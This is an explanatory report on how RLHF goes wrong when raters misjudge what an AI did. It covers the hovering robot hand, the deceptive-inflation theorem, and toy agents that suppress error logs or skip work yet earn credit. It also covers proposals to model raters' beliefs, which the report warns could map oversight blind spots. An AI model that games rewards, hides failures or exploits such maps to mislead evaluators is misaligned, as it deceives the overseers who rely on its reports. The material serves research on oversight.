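# Does modeling what human raters believe show an AI where oversight fails?

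## How training goes wrong when raters misperceive

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. In a well-known early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. Raters mistook this for a grasp, and training reinforced the behavior. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters estimate depth.

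The raters honestly reported what they saw, and the learning algorithm worked as designed, but training treated what looked like a grasp as a real one. This error is easy to spot in a video of a hand, but much harder to spot when an AI agent has worked for an hour with files and web pages that its rater never opens.

### How the method works

Researchers call the system being trained the policy because mathematically it is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A rater is a person who scores or compares what the policy does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes in detail the version of RLHF behind the robot hand. Training runs in a loop. The policy acts in a simulated environment. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behavior and shows them to a rater in pairs. The rater marks one clip as better, calls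 them equal, or declines to compare them. From these answers the researchers fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts a numerical reward for each step of behavior. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more of this predicted reward, and the new behavior supplies the next clips.

The fitting step rests on an assumption about how raters choose. Let r₁ and r₂ be the predicted rewards summed over two clips. The rater is supposed to pick the first clip with probability

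exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal sums give even odds, and the odds become more lopsided as the gap between the sums widens. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers until these odds match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything the policy does. Raters in these experiments took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and gave feedback on less than one percent of the policy's behavior. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons, which was less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy accumulated roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. For nearly all of its training, the policy is therefore rewarded based on predictions of the rater's judgments.

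Language models are trained in much the same way, with written answers in place of video clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, but it remains the main tool where quality is a matter of human judgment.

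Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a ten percent chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons. Misjudging the robot hand was a systematic error, because anyone watching from that camera would tend to misjudge it in the same direction whenever the hand was in that position. In the training data, such an error is indistinguishable from a preference. In this report, a blind spot is a kind of situation in which the evaluator systematically misjudges what the policy did.

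A rater's blind spot is also different from a fault in the reward model, though both can lead to bad behavior that scores well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this second problem, in which a policy pushed too hard against a learned reward may find outputs that score well but that people do not prefer. It recommends collecting fresh human judgments to expose that failure. Fresh judgments would not have exposed the problem with the hand, because people did prefer those clips and the reward model predicted their preference correctly. A second panel of raters with the same camera view would probably have preferred the same clips.

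### Evidence out of view and evidence too hard to judge

A rater can be wrong because the deciding fact is not on the screen. The hand's distance from the ball was not visible until the white lines were added. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a chatbot that browses the web. It reads pages its user never sees, and the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down can still become training data. Even a careful user cannot recover what those pages contained.

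A rater can also see everything and still fail to understand it. In the 2017 experiments, a policy trained on real human feedback never learned to beat the first level of the video game Q*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. Long records of agents' work raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) begin with evaluators who lack the time and capacity to review everything an agent did and therefore judge mainly by the final outcome.

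Another camera angle can help with a hidden fact, while a hard judgment calls for more time, more expertise or help with the analysis. The mathematics below was built for hidden facts, which are easier to formalize. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote *When Your AIs Deceive You*, suggested to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that it might also apply to hard judgments. If a chess program can examine ten times as many continuations as its opponent, the value of a position that the opponent never reached in its search is in effect a variable only the program can see. Emmons added that the paper proves nothing precise about this. Li and colleagues do treat a rater who has no time to look as one who cannot see. That seems reasonable for a log nobody reads, but less so for a proof that somebody reads and misunderstands, because that error depends on how the person reasons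 as well as on what information they had.

### The return as it looks to the rater

Lang and colleagues assume a policy that sees the full state of its environment and a rater who sees only part of it. Write s for everything that happened in one episode, from start to finish. The true return G(s) is the total value of that episode by the rater's own standards, the score the rater would give with full knowledge. What the rater actually gets is an observation O(s), such as a video or a log file. From it the rater forms a belief, a probability for each episode that might have produced what they saw, and judges the observation by the average return under that belief:

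G_obs(s) = the expected value of G(s′), with s′ drawn from the rater's belief given O(s).

G_obs is the return as it looks to the rater. In the robot hand example, the actual return G was low because the ball was still lying there, but G_obs was high because the rater thought a grasp was the most likely explanation of the picture.

Two quantities measure the gap between them. The overestimation error of an episode is

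E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

the amount by which it looks better than it is. The underestimation error is

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)),

the amount by which it looks worse. At most one of the two is above zero for any given episode. A policy produces many different episodes, so each policy has an average of each error, and it also has an average true return, J, and an average apparent return, J_obs.

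Lang and colleagues call ordinary RLHF naive because it interprets each comparison as if the rater had seen the whole episode. When observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation, the probability that a rater prefers episode s to episode s′ depends on G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′) through an invertible S-shaped curve. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can therefore work backward from how often raters choose each episode to the difference in return. It treats this as a difference in G, but it is a difference in G_obs, so more data makes the estimate of G_obs more precise without bringing it closer to G.

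A policy optimized on that estimate maximizes J_obs. Sometimes this does no harm, because the policy that looks best is also the best. The theorem that Lang and colleagues prove concerns the other cases. Let π_true be a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and π_naive a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. If observations are deterministic, then π_naive shows at least one of two faults relative to π_true:

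- Deceptive inflation: average overestimation error is higher under π_naive, and so is J_obs. The policy looks better than the truly optimal one, and part of the reason is that raters overrate it more.
- Overjustification: average underestimation error is lower under π_naive, and J is lower too. Raters underrate the policy less, but the work itself has suffered.

The proof uses the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G for every episode. It follows that, for every policy, average overestimation (E⁺) minus average underestimation (E⁻) equals J_obs − J. By assumption, π_naive has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π_true, so J_obs − J is larger for π_naive. π_naive must therefore have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. The same assumption satisfies the remaining conditions in the two definitions.

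Li and colleagues restate the result as an inequality that shows how large the distortion must be. The gap J_obs − J must be larger for π_naive than for π_true by at least J(π_true) − J(π_naive). A worse policy can be rated above a better one only if the raters' errors raise its rating, relative to the better policy's, by at least the difference in their real value.

Emmons illustrated both faults to Filan with a child who has been told to clean the house but would rather play outside. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping the dirt under the couch, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are watching television, can see that cleaning is under way. The overjustification keeps the parents better informed, but the cleaning takes longer and they miss part of their program. Filan wondered whether overjustification was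 so bad, since people worried about AI might like a system that works to keep them informed. Emmons agreed that it was more a trade-off between being informed and getting the task done than a new danger, and said one could see the lost efficiency as a consequence of being cautious.

Neither definition mentions intent. Lang and colleagues chose them to apply regardless of what happens inside the policy, and Emmons told Filan that they don't assume the policy can model how the rater forms beliefs. Trial and error is enough to produce the behavior they describe. If hovering in front of the ball earns more reward than fumbling for it, training will select hovering, even if nothing in the network represents a camera or a person behind it.

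### Two installation tasks

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a software agent that installs packages on a user's computer. The rater judges the agent from the log file alone.

In one task, the agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package that depends on it, either with normal logging or with error messages suppressed. If a suppressed attempt fails, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing the second package earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more because the user would rather know.

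Suppose that the second package installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees a silent log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. The rater then values the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. An openly logged failure is worth −4, and the rater values it correctly. Averaged over successes and failures, the agent that suppresses errors has a true return of 3 but an apparent return of 4.5, while the agent that logs them has a true and apparent return of 3.5. Naive training therefore picks the agent that hides its failures, which is deceptive inflation. A much more suspicious rater could make the same mistake, because with these values hiding a failure looks better than logging it until the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at five in six.

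In the other task, the agent installs one package and may then try a second, again with even odds of success. Normal logging prints nothing when the second installation succeeds, so a success looks the same as not having tried. The agent can switch on detailed logging to prove the installation, but the user dislikes the clutter. The table gives the average return of each option for two raters: a skeptic, who sees no output and puts the chance that the second package was installed at 10 percent, and a truster, who puts it at 90 percent. Returns are measured relative to installing only the first package.

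| What the agent does | True return | As it looks to the skeptic | As it looks to the truster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the second package | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tries it with normal logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries it with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Normal logging is the right choice, but neither rater's feedback leads to it. Under the skeptic, the agent learns to fill the log with unwanted proof, which is overjustification. Under the truster, it learns to skip the job and still get credit for it. Skipping counts as deceptive inflation, and technically as overjustification too, because it also removes the truster's slight underrating of honest work. The skeptic's mistake does much less harm in this example, losing half a point rather than two.

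Lang and colleagues also trained policies on these tasks. They used a simulated rater with a fixed belief, fitted a reward model to its choices, and computed the best policy for that reward model. The naive policies hid errors, logged too much or skipped the work where the theory predicted they would. The researchers then varied the rater's belief and the size of the penalties. In the driver task, the policy switched from one behavior to another exactly where they had calculated, and in the other task it did so in all but four cases. These results are a check on the algebra more than evidence about people, because the environments have only a handful of states and the rater follows the assumed formula by construction. Experiments with real raters are discussed later.

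The theorem describes policies that are fully optimal for J_obs and learned from unlimited comparisons, and it does not estimate how often the naive optimum differs from the true one. It also assumes that raters compute expected values and choose accordingly, which no person does. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem counts only what happens during the episode, and *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback given in hindsight, objects that this omits the harm misled users suffer later, when they act on what the AI system told them. The result does extend to direct preference optimization, a popular method that adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model, because those comparisons still reflect what raters believed.

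The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy was at work and reasoned perfectly about its environment. J_obs would then equal J for every policy, even if the rater saw nothing, because the rater would know how often the agent hides its failures and would lower the rating of a log that shows no errors by the right amount. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic during training because the policy keeps changing.

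In both installation tasks, the outcome depended on how the rater interprets a silent log, which naive training ignores. A belief model, meaning an explicit model of what a rater thinks happened given what they were shown, would supply that interpretation. The training process could then credit a thumbs-up to the behavior the rater thought they saw instead of the behavior that took place, and in some cases recover what the rater actually values. But comparing the belief model with a record of what the agent did also gives the overestimation error of every silent log, and so shows where bad work passes for good. To correct for raters' mistakes, the model has to describe them. The question is whether the policy being trained could come to use that description, and whether it would gain anything from it that trial and error does not already provide.

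## The case for modeling what raters believe

A rater who approves of the hovering robot hand is wrong about what the picture shows, but the approval is still correct information about the rater's values, because the rater wants the hand to grasp the ball. The approval would push the policy in the right direction if it were credited to grasping.

Belief modeling depends on separating raters' factual judgments, which can be wrong, from their value judgments, which only people can supply. The facts can often be checked against stored data, such as a ball's position in a simulator or a computer's list of installed packages. No stored data shows how much a user minds a cluttered log, so ratings may be the best evidence of that, even when they come from people who sometimes misread the situation.

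Most other remedies try to make raters right about the facts. Developers can ask them only easy questions, give them an AI assistant, or hand most of the judging to an AI system. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, it is unclear how practical these approaches are or how far they scale. The paper instead proposes modeling raters' knowledge and judgment explicitly, by adjusting the formula that links rewards to choices. The rest of RLHF stays the same.

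Researchers had already applied similar reasoning to people who control a system badly because they misunderstand it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites Reddy and colleagues (2018), who estimated what such people wrongly believed about how the system responds. It also cites Chan and colleagues (2021), who showed that human irrationality can even help a learner infer what someone wants, as long as the learner models that irrationality correctly.

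### Separating what happened from what it is worth

The most general version of the idea comes from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors. Lang and Forré describe behavior by its features, meaning the aspects of an episode that a rater might care about, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Their model has three parts:

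- λ(s) lists how strongly each feature is present in episode s.
- ε(o) lists how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present after seeing observation o.
- R lists what each feature is worth to the rater.

The true return is G(s) = ⟨λ(s), R⟩, the sum of each feature in λ(s) multiplied by its worth in R. The rater's feedback instead reflects ⟨ε(o), R⟩, which is another way to write G_obs. Both expressions use the same R, so anyone who can infer R from the feedback can combine it with the true features to recover G.

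Belief-aware training does this in three steps. It first uses the belief model to compute ε(o) for every clip the rater compared. It then fits R so that differences in ⟨ε(o), R⟩ reproduce the rater's choices, using the same S-shaped curve as ordinary RLHF. Finally, it rewards each new episode s with ⟨λ(s), R⟩. The rater's beliefs affect how R is fitted to old feedback, but the policy is rewarded only for features actually present in the episode.

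The last step requires a way to find the true features, which is easy for the position of a simulated ball but hard for the soundness of a long proof. If only the policy has information about what happened, the designers face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report information it has about things its overseers cannot see. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described this problem as unsolved. Belief modeling therefore helps most where good records exist but raters lack the time or access to use them.

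Adding up features can also work when a feature's value depends on context. A firm grip is good on a ball and bad on an egg, so the model can include "firm grip on an egg" as a separate feature. In the extreme case, every possible episode is its own feature, ε(o) is a list of probabilities, and R is a list of returns. Lang and colleagues had analyzed this version a year earlier.

### One hand and two cameras

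Suppose that the hand can either grasp the ball, which is worth g to the rater, or hover in front of it, which is worth h. The two look the same from the front, and the rater is 90 percent sure of a grasp in both cases. From the side, the rater can see when the hand is hovering. The rater scores the front view 0.9 and the side view of a hovering hand 0.

Naive training rewards a hovering hand with 0.9 whenever the front camera is filming. A real grasp earns no more than that and is harder to do, so the policy has every incentive to hover. Belief-aware training uses what the rater believed in each view:

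0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9 (front)

h = 0 (side)

The solution is g = 1 and h = 0, so hovering now gets no reward, even in front of the camera that fools the rater. If the rater compares the two clips instead of scoring them, the difference of 0.9 between the views gives g − h = 1, which still makes a grasp worth one point more than hovering.

The rater in this example was never certain that a clip showed a grasp, but the value of a grasp can still be calculated from the rater's two scores. Ten ninths of the front-view belief minus one ninth of the side-view belief equals certainty of a grasp, so the same combination of the scores gives the value of a grasp, which is 1. This calculation needs both the score based on a wrong belief and the score based on a correct one.

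If a clear view, such as the side camera's, is easy to get and shows all that matters, the designers should use it for every evaluation. Belief modeling is useful when clear views are hard to get, as when an expert needs a day to check an agent's work, because a few of them can make it possible to interpret a large amount of feedback that is easier to collect. It can also help when no single view shows everything but different views hide different things. Lang and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of mixing some evaluations based on full information with many that take less effort, and looking for the best trade-off between them.

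### What feedback cannot determine

Without the side camera, only the first equation remains. It still allows g = 1 and h = 0, but g = 0 and h = 9 fits just as well, because a 10 percent chance of something worth 9 also produces a score of 0.9. A learner that chose the second pair would conclude that the rater values hovering and places no value on grasping. The policy would then hover even if grasping were just as easy, which is worse than the tie that naive training produces. The belief model and the feedback are correct with or without the side camera.

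Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined. They write the rater's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each episode. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to an episode after an observation. Multiplying B by the true returns G gives the apparent returns, and feedback depends only on these. A change to G therefore doesn't affect feedback if it averages to zero under every belief the rater holds. These changes form the kernel of B, written ker B. With the front camera alone, the kernel consists of the multiples of (−1, 9). Making a grasp worth 1 less and hovering worth 9 more, for example, leaves the score at 0.9. Adding the side camera would reveal this change, because the side-view score would rise from 0 to 9.

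Some invisible changes are impossible for another reason. The return of an episode is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, so two episodes that share states cannot have completely independent returns. A second matrix, Γ, converts rewards for states into returns for episodes, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that can arise in this way. The ambiguity is the overlap of the two sets:

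ker B ∩ im Γ.

Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons and a correct belief model determine G up to this overlap and an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but the overlap can.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity about the return. If nothing else restricts the possible values, completeness requires that the true features of every episode be a weighted combination of the features the rater believed in at one time or another. In the two-camera example, the features of a certain grasp were such a combination. A rater who is often wrong can still provide enough information if their beliefs vary in the right ways.

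Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who approves a program after overlooking a security vulnerability in it. The approval is not evidence of how bad the rater thinks vulnerabilities are, since the rater did not think there was one. If the rater notices similar vulnerabilities in other programs and marks those programs down, training can learn a negative value for the feature and apply it to the program in which the rater missed it. This works only if the missed vulnerability and the noticed ones share a feature that the rater cares about. If raters always miss some kind of flaw and it has its own feature, no amount of their feedback will reveal that feature's value.

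### A test on the installation tasks

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on two versions of each installation task, giving the learner the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Belief-aware training found the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while naive training found it in none.

Two of the successes came from the task in which a successful installation prints nothing. With the belief model, the agent correctly chose normal logging under both the skeptic and the truster. This task has no ambiguity because no assignment of rewards to individual states could produce the change in returns that the feedback would miss.

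The driver task does leave the reward function ambiguous. A successful second installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback reveals only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function can therefore put an enormous value on success with suppressed errors and still fit the rater's choices perfectly. In the version with even odds of success, the belief-aware agent kept hiding its failures, as the naive one had.

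In the other version of the driver task, the second package installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater assumes that a silent log hides a failure nine times in ten. The agent should install the driver and stop. Naive training makes it attempt the second installation anyway, with full error messages, because stopping would look suspicious to the rater. The belief-aware agent stopped, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the feedback was also compatible with worse answers.

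The theory thus guaranteed two of the three successes. The experiment shows that the correction can work when a learner receives a perfect belief model, but not whether anyone could build one for a real rater. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than naive training does. They suggest looking for algorithms that choose safe return functions from those that fit, or that act cautiously while those functions conflict. In the two-camera example, a cautious learner with only the front view could detect that its feedback fits opposite conclusions about hovering and request another angle.

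An AI cannot infer the belief model from ratings alone either. A front-view score of 0.9 for hovering could come from a rater who mistakes it for a grasp, or from one who recognizes it and likes it almost as much as a grasp. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot infer both a person's values and how that person turns values into choices. A second camera helps, since a rater who recognized hovering from both angles should score it the same both times. If the scores differ, at least one of the beliefs is wrong, but somebody still has to work out which one.

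### How accurate the belief model has to be

Any real belief model will contain errors. Lang and colleagues prove that small ones are tolerable if the ambiguity vanishes. Suppose that the belief matrix used in training differs from the true one by at most ρ, where ρ is sufficiently small, and that the learner chooses the return function G̃ whose predicted feedback comes closest to the actual feedback. Then

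‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list of returns, and Q is a number that depends on the rater's true beliefs. Halving the error in the belief model halves the bound. The theorem also yields a limit on how much true return the resulting policy can lose compared with the best one.

In the two-camera example, the correction still works when the belief model is off by a fairly large amount. If the model assumes that the front view makes the rater 80 percent sure of a grasp, when the rater is actually 90 percent sure, the equations give g = 1.125 and h = 0. The value of a grasp is somewhat too high, but hovering still has no value.

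The theorem is less reassuring when Q is large, which happens when different observations leave the rater with almost the same belief. Suppose that the second camera stands close to the first instead of at the side, so that the rater is 85 percent sure of a grasp from there, again whatever the hand does. With true values of 1 for a grasp and 0 for hovering, the two scores are 0.9 and 0.85. Suppose also that the belief model is right about the first camera but uses 92 percent for the second. The learner can then fit the lower score from a supposedly surer rater only by giving hovering a higher value than a grasp. The equations give g = 0.65 and h = 3.15. An error of seven percentage points has made hovering the best policy, although the true belief matrix leaves no ambiguity.

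So a belief model has to be most accurate about the differences between situations that raters find nearly alike, and those differences are probably the hardest to measure. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports that when a learner has to estimate hidden facts itself, whether its estimates improve the learned reward depends on how accurate they are and on what preference data is available. These estimates are the learner's beliefs, not the rater's, but the lesson about accuracy is similar.

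### Covering the rater's beliefs

Nobody can write down the full belief matrix of a person judging complicated work. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs differ between people and that people do not form beliefs about every detail of an environment. They recommend modeling expectations about the features that matter for reward. Li and colleagues object that belief models still need hand-specified belief states, which do not transfer to open-ended agent tasks.

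Lang and Forré relax the requirement that designers know which features a rater thinks in. It is enough for the designers to have a belief model that covers the rater's own. One belief model covers another when the same linear map expresses each feature of the second as a combination of features of the first, both for what happened and for what the rater believes happened.

Suppose a rater thinks only in terms of grasping and hovering, while a larger model has separate features for grasping with the palm and grasping with the fingertips. For the front view, the larger model represents the rater as believing there is a 60 percent chance of a palm grasp, a 30 percent chance of a fingertip grasp and a 10 percent chance of hovering. The two grasp figures add up to the rater's 90 percent belief in a grasp. The larger model covers the rater's model if the same addition also converts the true features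 of every episode into the rater's terms.

Lang and Forré prove that a belief model is enough to recover the correct returns, G, if it is complete and covers the rater's belief model. Translating the rater's values into this model's features gives one set of weights that fits the feedback and produces the correct returns. Because the model is complete, every other set of weights that fits the feedback must produce the same returns. Training can therefore use any weights that fit the feedback, and nobody has to know the translation.

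A larger set of features makes it easier for the model to cover the rater's beliefs but harder for it to be complete. If p, f and h are the values of a palm grasp, a fingertip grasp and hovering, the two cameras give 0.6p + 0.3f + 0.1h = 0.9 and h = 0. The sensible solution is p = f = 1, but p = 2 and f = −1 also fits, and it makes a fingertip grasp worse than hovering. To rule that out, the designers would need another view for which the rater's probabilities for the two grasps have a ratio other than 2 to 1, or a good reason to assume that the rater values the grasps equally. A model with thousands of features would need similarly varied observations, or strong assumptions about which values are plausible.

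### Building the model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose to get these features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, like the ones behind chatbots. Such a network represents many concepts internally, so its features may well be rich enough to express those of a human rater. The network would supply the true features when run on the full record of an episode, and an adapted version would supply the features as the rater believes them to be. The designers would fit weights to the rater's feedback using the adapted version's features, then apply the same weights to the true features.

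They suggest several ways to adapt the network, such as prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or finetuning it (training it further) until it represents what people believe. They also suggest using an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during training when the network knew less, in the hope that its understanding is closer to a person's. In each case, comparing the adapted version with the original would also show where raters go wrong, which is why the method raises concern.

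Lang and Forré had not tested the construction when they proposed it, and they call it preliminary and speculative. It assumes that the network's features cover the rater's, that the adapted version represents the rater's actual mistakes, and that a weight has the same meaning in both versions. The theorem about covering also requires an exact match, and they had no corresponding theory for a model that covers the rater's beliefs only approximately.

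Later studies have tested one part of this approach, a language model's ability to think like someone who knows less than it does. Prompting has produced poor results. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six had taken. They told six language models to answer as a typical pupil of ten or eleven would, and added that the pupil may not always be right. The models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for the real pupils. Random guessing produced a distribution of individual scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

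Better models were worse at imitating children because they scored too high. GPT-5.4 outscored the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash outscored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Prompting Norwegian personas in Norwegian did not solve the problem. Models also struggled to imitate people in other experiments. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), models playing someone bad at mathematics often made a suitable mistake, then corrected it and reached the right answer. The researchers suspected this was because models are trained to reflect on their mistakes. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), prompting models to act like a human participant barely changed how humanlike their choices were.

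A belief model that overrates the rater in this way would defeat its purpose by repeating the mistake of naive training. If the adapted network detects hovering from the front view, training will treat the rater as having recognized it too and will count the rater's approval as a liking for hovering. The error would be largest for subtle flaws that a capable network detects and a person does not, which are the cases where belief modeling is supposed to help.

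Some evidence supports the other two routes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) finds that pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, can reproduce many typical human false beliefs and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do. This gives some support to using an earlier checkpoint, but one that makes human mistakes at the wrong rate would still predict raters' beliefs incorrectly. The researchers are exploring a second model that estimates how likely a given person is to know a fact and lets the first model use the fact with that probability. For finetuning, Balog and Bakken point to earlier work in education, including a 2024 study by Sonkar and colleagues, who trained language models to reproduce secondary school students' common algebra errors. That approach needs examples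 of the errors, which are easier to collect for algebra homework than for work that raters do not know they have misjudged.

Balog and Bakken had more success when they restricted what the model could use. To mimic a child's working memory, their simulator extracts a limited number of statements from the text and answers the questions from those alone. This significantly narrowed the gap between simulated and real pupils across several language models.

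The same approach suits raters who are wrong because they could not see a fact. The designers can give the adapted network only the log or video that the rater saw, so that it has no access to the hidden facts, though it may still draw better conclusions from the log than a person would. Errors of judgment are harder to imitate, because the network gets the same flawed proof as the rater and has to miss the same error. The limit on memory is a step toward this, but it targets the overall spread of pupils' scores and the difficulty of each question, while a belief model would have to reproduce the particular mistake behind a particular rating.

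None of these experiments used the simulated beliefs to infer a reward. They show that a simple prompt, one of the proposed ways to build the belief model, is unlikely to be good enough, and that controlling what information the network receives is more promising.

### What real raters believe

Finetuning or checking a belief model would require data on what actual raters believe. The study by Dandekar and colleagues shows that researchers can collect such data and that beliefs affect ratings, though it concerns what raters think an AI system can do, not what they think happened in a clip.

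The researchers recruited 259 people to judge a simulated self-driving car and kept 46 in each of three groups after quality checks and balancing. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove the same route legally, once quickly and once more cautiously. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video.

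Dandekar and colleagues checked that the videos had changed beliefs by asking participants which skills the car still needed to learn and having GPT-4 rate how safe the written answers made the car sound. The ratings were lower after the crash video. Designers could similarly ask raters what they think an agent did and compare the answers with a belief model. The measurement would be imperfect, because the question might make people look more closely than they otherwise would.

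A simulation in the same paper shows how much a rater's mistaken belief can reduce an agent's performance. The agent moved through a small grid with a goal and some cliffs, and a simulated rater's preferences between routes depended on how often it expected the agent to act at random. When the agent never acted at random and the rater knew this, training produced an average return of 7.9. When the rater expected random actions 10 percent of the time, the return fell to 3.5. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but when the agent did act at random 10 percent of the time, a rater who expected no random actions produced better results than one who knew the truth.

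Unlike Lang and Forré, who propose modeling raters' beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues would change those beliefs by showing raters representative examples of what the current policy does before asking for their preferences. They warn that choosing examples that hide the policy's failures would be manipulation. The two approaches are compatible, and informing raters may make their beliefs easier to model. But if one short video can shift people's preferences, a belief model fitted at the start of training may be out of date by the end, after raters have watched the policy improve or caught it cheating.

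Raters also bring their own biases and knowledge to the task. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) warns that biases can lead human evaluators into systematic errors, even under procedures meant to help them check the work of more capable models. It also reanalyzes earlier, encouraging results and finds that the evaluators probably owed some of their success to knowledge the models lacked. A belief model built from a foundation model would have to represent both the rater's biases, which a capable network may not share, and any knowledge the rater has that the network lacks.

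## The case that a belief model is a map of blind spots

The more accurately a belief model reproduces raters' mistakes, the more it reveals about how to mislead them. Lang and Forré's notation can express this worry exactly.

### One quantity with two uses

The return as it looks to the rater is ⟨ε(O(s)), R⟩, and the true return is ⟨λ(s), R⟩. Subtracting the second from the first gives

G_obs(s) − G(s) = ⟨ε(O(s)) − λ(s), R⟩.

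The right-hand side takes the amount by which the rater's belief in each feature exceeds the truth, multiplies it by the feature's worth, and adds up the results. When the total is positive, it is the overestimation error. Belief-aware training has to keep this total out of the reward, while a policy would gain the most undeserved credit by making it as large as possible.

In the two-camera example, a grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0. When the hand hovers, a rater watching from the front is 90% sure it has grasped the object, so the gap between the rater's estimate and the true value is 0.9. From the side, the gap for hovering is 0. A real grasp filmed from the front has a gap of −0.1, because the rater is only 90% sure of it. Designers can use these gaps to work out how much to correct each rating, but a cheating AI can also use them to choose which camera to hover in front of.

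Mapping blind spots takes more than the belief model ε, which gives the rater's likely interpretation of a silent log but not whether the log hides a failure. Somebody who has only ε can choose observations that raters like, but finding where raters are wrong also requires λ, a model of what really happened. The values R determine which of these mistakes affect the rater's judgment. A rater who is mistaken about the color of the table still judges the grasp correctly, because color has no weight in R.

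A policy may already have the other two parts and lack only ε. An agent that suppresses an error message has direct evidence that it did so, and a language model trained on human writing can guess that users dislike failed installations.

A belief model good enough for training would also be especially revealing about where oversight fails. It has to cover both programs where raters notice a security vulnerability and programs where they overlook one, because feedback cannot show how bad a flaw is if raters never notice it. Comparing the two would show which ways of writing a program hide the vulnerability.

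This information leads to harm only if three conditions hold:

- The policy can reach the information.
- The policy can still fool some evaluator it meets, such as a later rater, a user or an auditor.
- The policy's behavior responds to what evaluators will think.

The 2017 robot hand fooled its raters without meeting the third condition, so a map of their blind spots would not have changed its behavior.

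### What the policy could learn from it

Some researchers would prefer AI systems to have no such information. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for more work on advanced AI that does without "human models", meaning learned models of people's preferences, approval or thinking. A belief model is a human model in this sense.

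They acknowledge that human models are hard to avoid. A system that designs public transport has to account for passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. They also expect a system trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Today's language models already learn from human text, so the remaining choice is how much more human modeling to add.

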